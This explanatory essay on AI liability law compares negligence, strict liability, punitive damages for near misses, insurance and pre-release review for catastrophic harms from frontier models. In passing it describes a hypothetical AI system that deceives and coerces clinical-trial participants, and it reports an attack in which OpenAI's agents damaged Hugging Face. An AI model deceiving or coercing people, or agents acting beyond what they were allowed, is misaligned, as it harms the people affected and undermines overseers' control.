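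How much victims could collect depends on the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, had more than $300 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of 2024 and could probably pay for the attack. A younger developer's value may consist mostly of expected profits, which could vanish within days of a disaster. Companies can also put dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets, since a parent company, like other shareholders, generally does not have to pay the subsidiary's debts. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. A frontier developer could not split itself up so easily, because training a model takes enormous capital.

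### What the arithmetic leaves out

A catastrophe would cost the developer more than damages. Customers might leave and staff might resign. If shareholders lost $70 billion of future business that no victim could have collected, their total loss would be $100 billion, and the developer would again have reason to buy the precautions at 1 in 500. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational risk from litigation deters companies more than the money they might have to pay.

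Concern for reputation is a less reliable incentive for care when the victims are not the developer's customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces discipline companies mainly over accidents that hurt their customers. He notes that a famous AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would bear only part of that loss. A developer that considers itself too important to fail may also expect the government to rescue it.

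Managers have their own reasons to be careful, since they would probably lose their jobs and much of their wealth if the company collapsed, even if the government rescued it. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the companies keenest to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages has little effect on someone who believes the risk is negligible. Any damages would also come late, since years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment.

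Liability can even make a company more reckless after a disaster. A developer facing a judgment that would bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. He thinks negligence law slightly discourages such gambles, because the developer may still win its case and would not want the jury to see it act carelessly again.

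### The incentive not to investigate

A company that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence that victims can use against it, including to claim punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that lawyers in toxic-substance cases have long seen companies avoid creating such evidence. Regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer products counter this incentive by requiring tests or disclosure, but developers of frontier models face much less regulatory pressure to test or disclose. He finds the disincentive to test especially disturbing in AI because society depends on developers to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well.

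The same incentive can influence how a developer releases a model. If it publishes the weights, it will have no logs, and victims will struggle to prove that an attacker used its model. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the company's exposure to liability, even though it is the riskier form of release. Under negligence law, the developer also has a reason for caution, because a jury may find this careless. According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability would remove that reason.

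The duty to test limits how much developers gain by not knowing their models' risks, but victims still have to show what the missing test would have found. Some courts make this easier. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Hardly anyone had ever taken so much, so no study could show that the excess caused her illness. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Victims of an attack with a pathogen could ask for the same inference, although they would still need evidence that the attacker had used the model.

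Mandatory reporting only partly offsets the incentive not to investigate, because the disclosure statutes largely let developers design their own assessments. Legislatures could also protect companies that investigate. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to study and document risks, or treating this work as evidence of reasonable care. Aviation offers a precedent. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have generally avoided penalties for them, and federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits. These rules encourage candour while letting plaintiffs prove the facts in other ways. Similar rules would work less well for AI, because most of the facts about a model's dangerous abilities may exist only in the developer's tests. Without those tests, victims would lose their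 best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using test results to obtain punitive damages if the developer had reported the results promptly and acted on them.

Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties for companies that do not investigate. A developer that lost a negligence case would owe extra damages if it had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could also be personally liable. That could worry a director even when the company's insolvency would not, although no director could pay more than a small fraction of a $100 billion loss. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully counteract the incentive not to investigate.

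### Which remedy addresses which failure

The threat of damages can fail to make a developer careful enough because victims cannot prove a breach, because the developer cannot pay, because it has hidden or avoided evidence of the risk, or because the law acts only after the harm. No proposed remedy addresses all four problems.

| Remedy | Unproven breach | Unpayable damages | Hidden risks | Late action |
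|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | No | Little or no help | No |
| Punitive damages for near misses | No | Partly, as a deterrent | No, and may make them worse | Partly |
| Extra damages for failing to investigate | No | Slightly, if directors must pay | Partly | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Up to the policy limit | If the insurer inspects | Yes, if required before release |
| Review before release | No | Only by preventing harm | Yes, if reviewers can demand tests | Yes |

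### Strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better safety practices, whereas negligence law requires them only to adopt established ones. The difference matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

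The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a strict-liability law for the largest disasters. The law would apply if a model trained with more than 10^26 operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any 12 months. All the frontier developers behind the model would be jointly liable, so victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

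Under this bill, the victims in the hypothetical would not have to argue over the four weeks of testing, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the attack and would still depend on the developer's assets. The institute says that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can absorb, but it does not mention compulsory insurance or a compensation fund in its summary of the bill.

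According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Rhode Island's 2025 bill S0358 would have made developers liable for some injuries even if they had taken considerable care. The bill covered injuries to people other than the model's users, if the model did something that would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human.

Without legislation, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability of this kind. They have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, even when using the item is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also excludes activities in common use from that category, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be widespread.

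Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability does not account for benefits to outsiders. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking a useful answer that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for that particular capability would, and no government could easily administer one for every use of a model.

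He also argues that negligence gives better incentives to a developer that might go bankrupt. One of his examples, used earlier to illustrate the Hand formula, involves a possible $200 billion catastrophe and three safety regimes. He supposes the developer has only $5 billion in assets. The next table shows the developer's total cost under each regime in millions of dollars, including the price of the regime and the damages it could expect to pay.

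| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires the $50 million regime | Negligence, if the court requires the $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

A developer with $5 billion does best under strict liability by buying only the $10 million regime. Under negligence, it buys the $50 million regime if that is enough to satisfy the court. But the Hand formula requires the $200 million regime, and the developer would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy than buy that. The $200 million regime would be its cheapest choice only if it had more than $30 billion under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore has the advantage Ramakrishnan describes,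 but the advantage is limited and depends on developers expecting courts to judge their precautions accurately.

The advantage may be larger inside a company than these figures suggest. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell executives that thorough testing might keep the company from being held liable. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and Ramakrishnan expects businesspeople and programmers to have more influence over the decision.

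This advantage could disappear if Ball's doubts about foreseeability are right. If foreseeability sets no real limit, and a jury can always think of another precaution after a catastrophe, liability for frontier AI could become strict in practice even if courts still called it negligence. Developers would then gain little from being careful. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball describes how liability without fault moved from the fringes of the law as industrial technology became more overtly dangerous. In a later part of the series, he says that people who now want more liability for AI "have a point".

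His concern is plausible for a disaster that kills thousands, because jurors would find it hard to award the families nothing. It is less convincing as a general prediction. Juries often find for defendants who have seriously injured someone, and doctors win most of the malpractice cases that go to trial. A judge can also reject a claim if the victims cannot name an available precaution that would probably have worked.

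### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does not solve the problem of insolvency, so Weil proposes to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident occurs that could easily have been much worse. This proposal remains part of his framework, along with strict liability and insurance, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026).

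In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

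S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm too large for the developer to compensate, given what it knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. In the last fraction, E_P measures how closely the catastrophic risk is linked to the plaintiff's type of injury, and E_A is the average of that measure across compensable injuries. E_P is 1 if halving the plaintiff's type of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk. This fraction makes awards larger for accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe, so a developer cannot escape the award by preventing only unrelated small harms.

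The figures in the clinical trial example work only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had only a 1 in 10 chance, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion. The formula corrects for this because C_T falls from $10 million to $1 million, which raises each award to $200 million and the total to $20 billion. But a developer might be unable to pay that either, and insolvency is the problem the awards were meant to solve. The rarer the near misses, the larger the awards must be, and the harder they are to pay. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his approach fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

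A jury would also need to estimate N. Weil suggests using model evaluations to work out, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the model is to have the necessary ability and how likely it is to use it. But for a risk not ruled out, those evaluations have already failed to give a clear answer. Weil replies that regulators would face the same uncertainty earlier, before an accident had revealed anything about the system.

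The legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change that rule, but they could not change the US Constitution's limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. The court had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe.

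The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event Weil has in mind, because OpenAI's agents did limited damage in a way that suggested they could do more. The hypothetical pathogen attack is less likely to be preceded by such an event, because an attacker who fails in the laboratory usually injures nobody, so nobody could sue. Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong new reason to conceal these incidents.

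### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make developers pay for a catastrophic risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required the developer in the hypothetical to insure against the full $100 billion loss. At a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, an insurer would have to charge $1 billion just to cover its expected payments. If the precautions lowered the chance to 1 in 125, the premium could fall to $800 million. The $200 million saving would equal the cost of the precautions, restoring the break-even point of 1 in 500.

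Insurance rewards a developer for being careful only if the premium depends on the developer's risk. If the insurer charged every developer the same amount, a developer would save nothing by being careful, and it would have less to fear than when its own $30 billion was at stake. Economists call this effect moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, adjusting premiums, making customers bear part of each loss and refusing cover to those who ignore safety conditions.

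Trout finds that insurers sometimes reduce harm in this way and sometimes increase it, for example by underpricing risks to win customers or by encouraging superficial compliance. He thinks they could do the most good in frontier AI if a single specialised insurer covered the few leading developers, for catastrophic risks only. Ideally its customers would own it, as in a mutual, because each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster. He would forbid pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, although he says it did not fund his research.

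Two studies of American fuel and drilling businesses show that companies take more care when they cannot leave others to pay for the damage they cause. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent after Michigan replaced a public fund with private insurance priced according to risk. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds or obtain similar cover, about 6 per cent of them left the market at once. These were mostly small firms, often with poor environmental records, and pollution problems then fell sharply. The studies are much weaker evidence on whether an insurer could price a pathogen attack, because such attacks are too rare to provide the kind of statistics available for leaking tanks.

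Nuclear power is closer in scale. American operators must buy about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect and grade their plants, and the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants considers its grades when setting premiums. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but federal regulators were also tightening their rules, so the improvement cannot be attributed to insurance alone.

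The nuclear pool would cover less than a sixth of the $100 billion loss in the hypothetical, and it draws on about 90 reactors whose designs change slowly. An AI mutual would have perhaps half a dozen members, each releasing new models every few months. Weil also rejects the American scheme's cap on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but no one can write rules that would make every powerful AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

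Unlimited liability did not stop managers at Tepco, which ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, from delaying a precaution when they had an alarming estimate but no proof. Japan's nuclear operators were strictly liable for unlimited damages, but they had to arrange cover of only ¥120 billion per site. In 2008 Tepco staff estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked for more research instead of building higher defences. After the 2011 disaster the company owed more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, and it survived only with government money. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay Tepco about ¥13 trillion, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2025 after finding that the available estimates had not made the tsunami sufficiently foreseeable.

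The hardest practical question for AI is the amount of cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually limit their cover and may find risks this uncertain and large uninsurable. Weil would accept that a developer could not release a model if it could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk. The insurer would then have much the same role as a licensing authority.

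### Licensing and review before release

A public licensing authority would require the developer to justify the release before anyone was hurt. In the hypothetical, the tests could not rule out that the model would substantially help a novice. A reviewer who read that result could have ordered four more weeks of testing without proving causation or naming a victim. The developer's limited assets would not weaken the order.

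Drug regulation shows how review before release can work when evidence is incomplete. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it harmed unborn children, but she thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where most of the mothers affected had received it through trials. However, a reviewer of frontier models would have much weaker testing methods than the established ones Kelsey could rely on.

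Weil objects that regulators understand the technology less well than developers do, and that their rules would be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Rules can spread known precautions effectively but do little to make companies look for new ones. He blames prescriptive regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the United States. A regulator that demanded proof of safety could similarly block any model whose risks no available test can rule out, however useful the model was.

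Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent parties checking their work before any harm occurs. He thinks liability is not enough on its own, because every form of it gives companies some reason to avoid evidence and none can make them pay more than they have. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep negligence law alongside any regulator, because a single agency is easier for the industry to influence than courts in 50 states, and because a developer that has satisfied the agency would still have to consider what a jury might expect.
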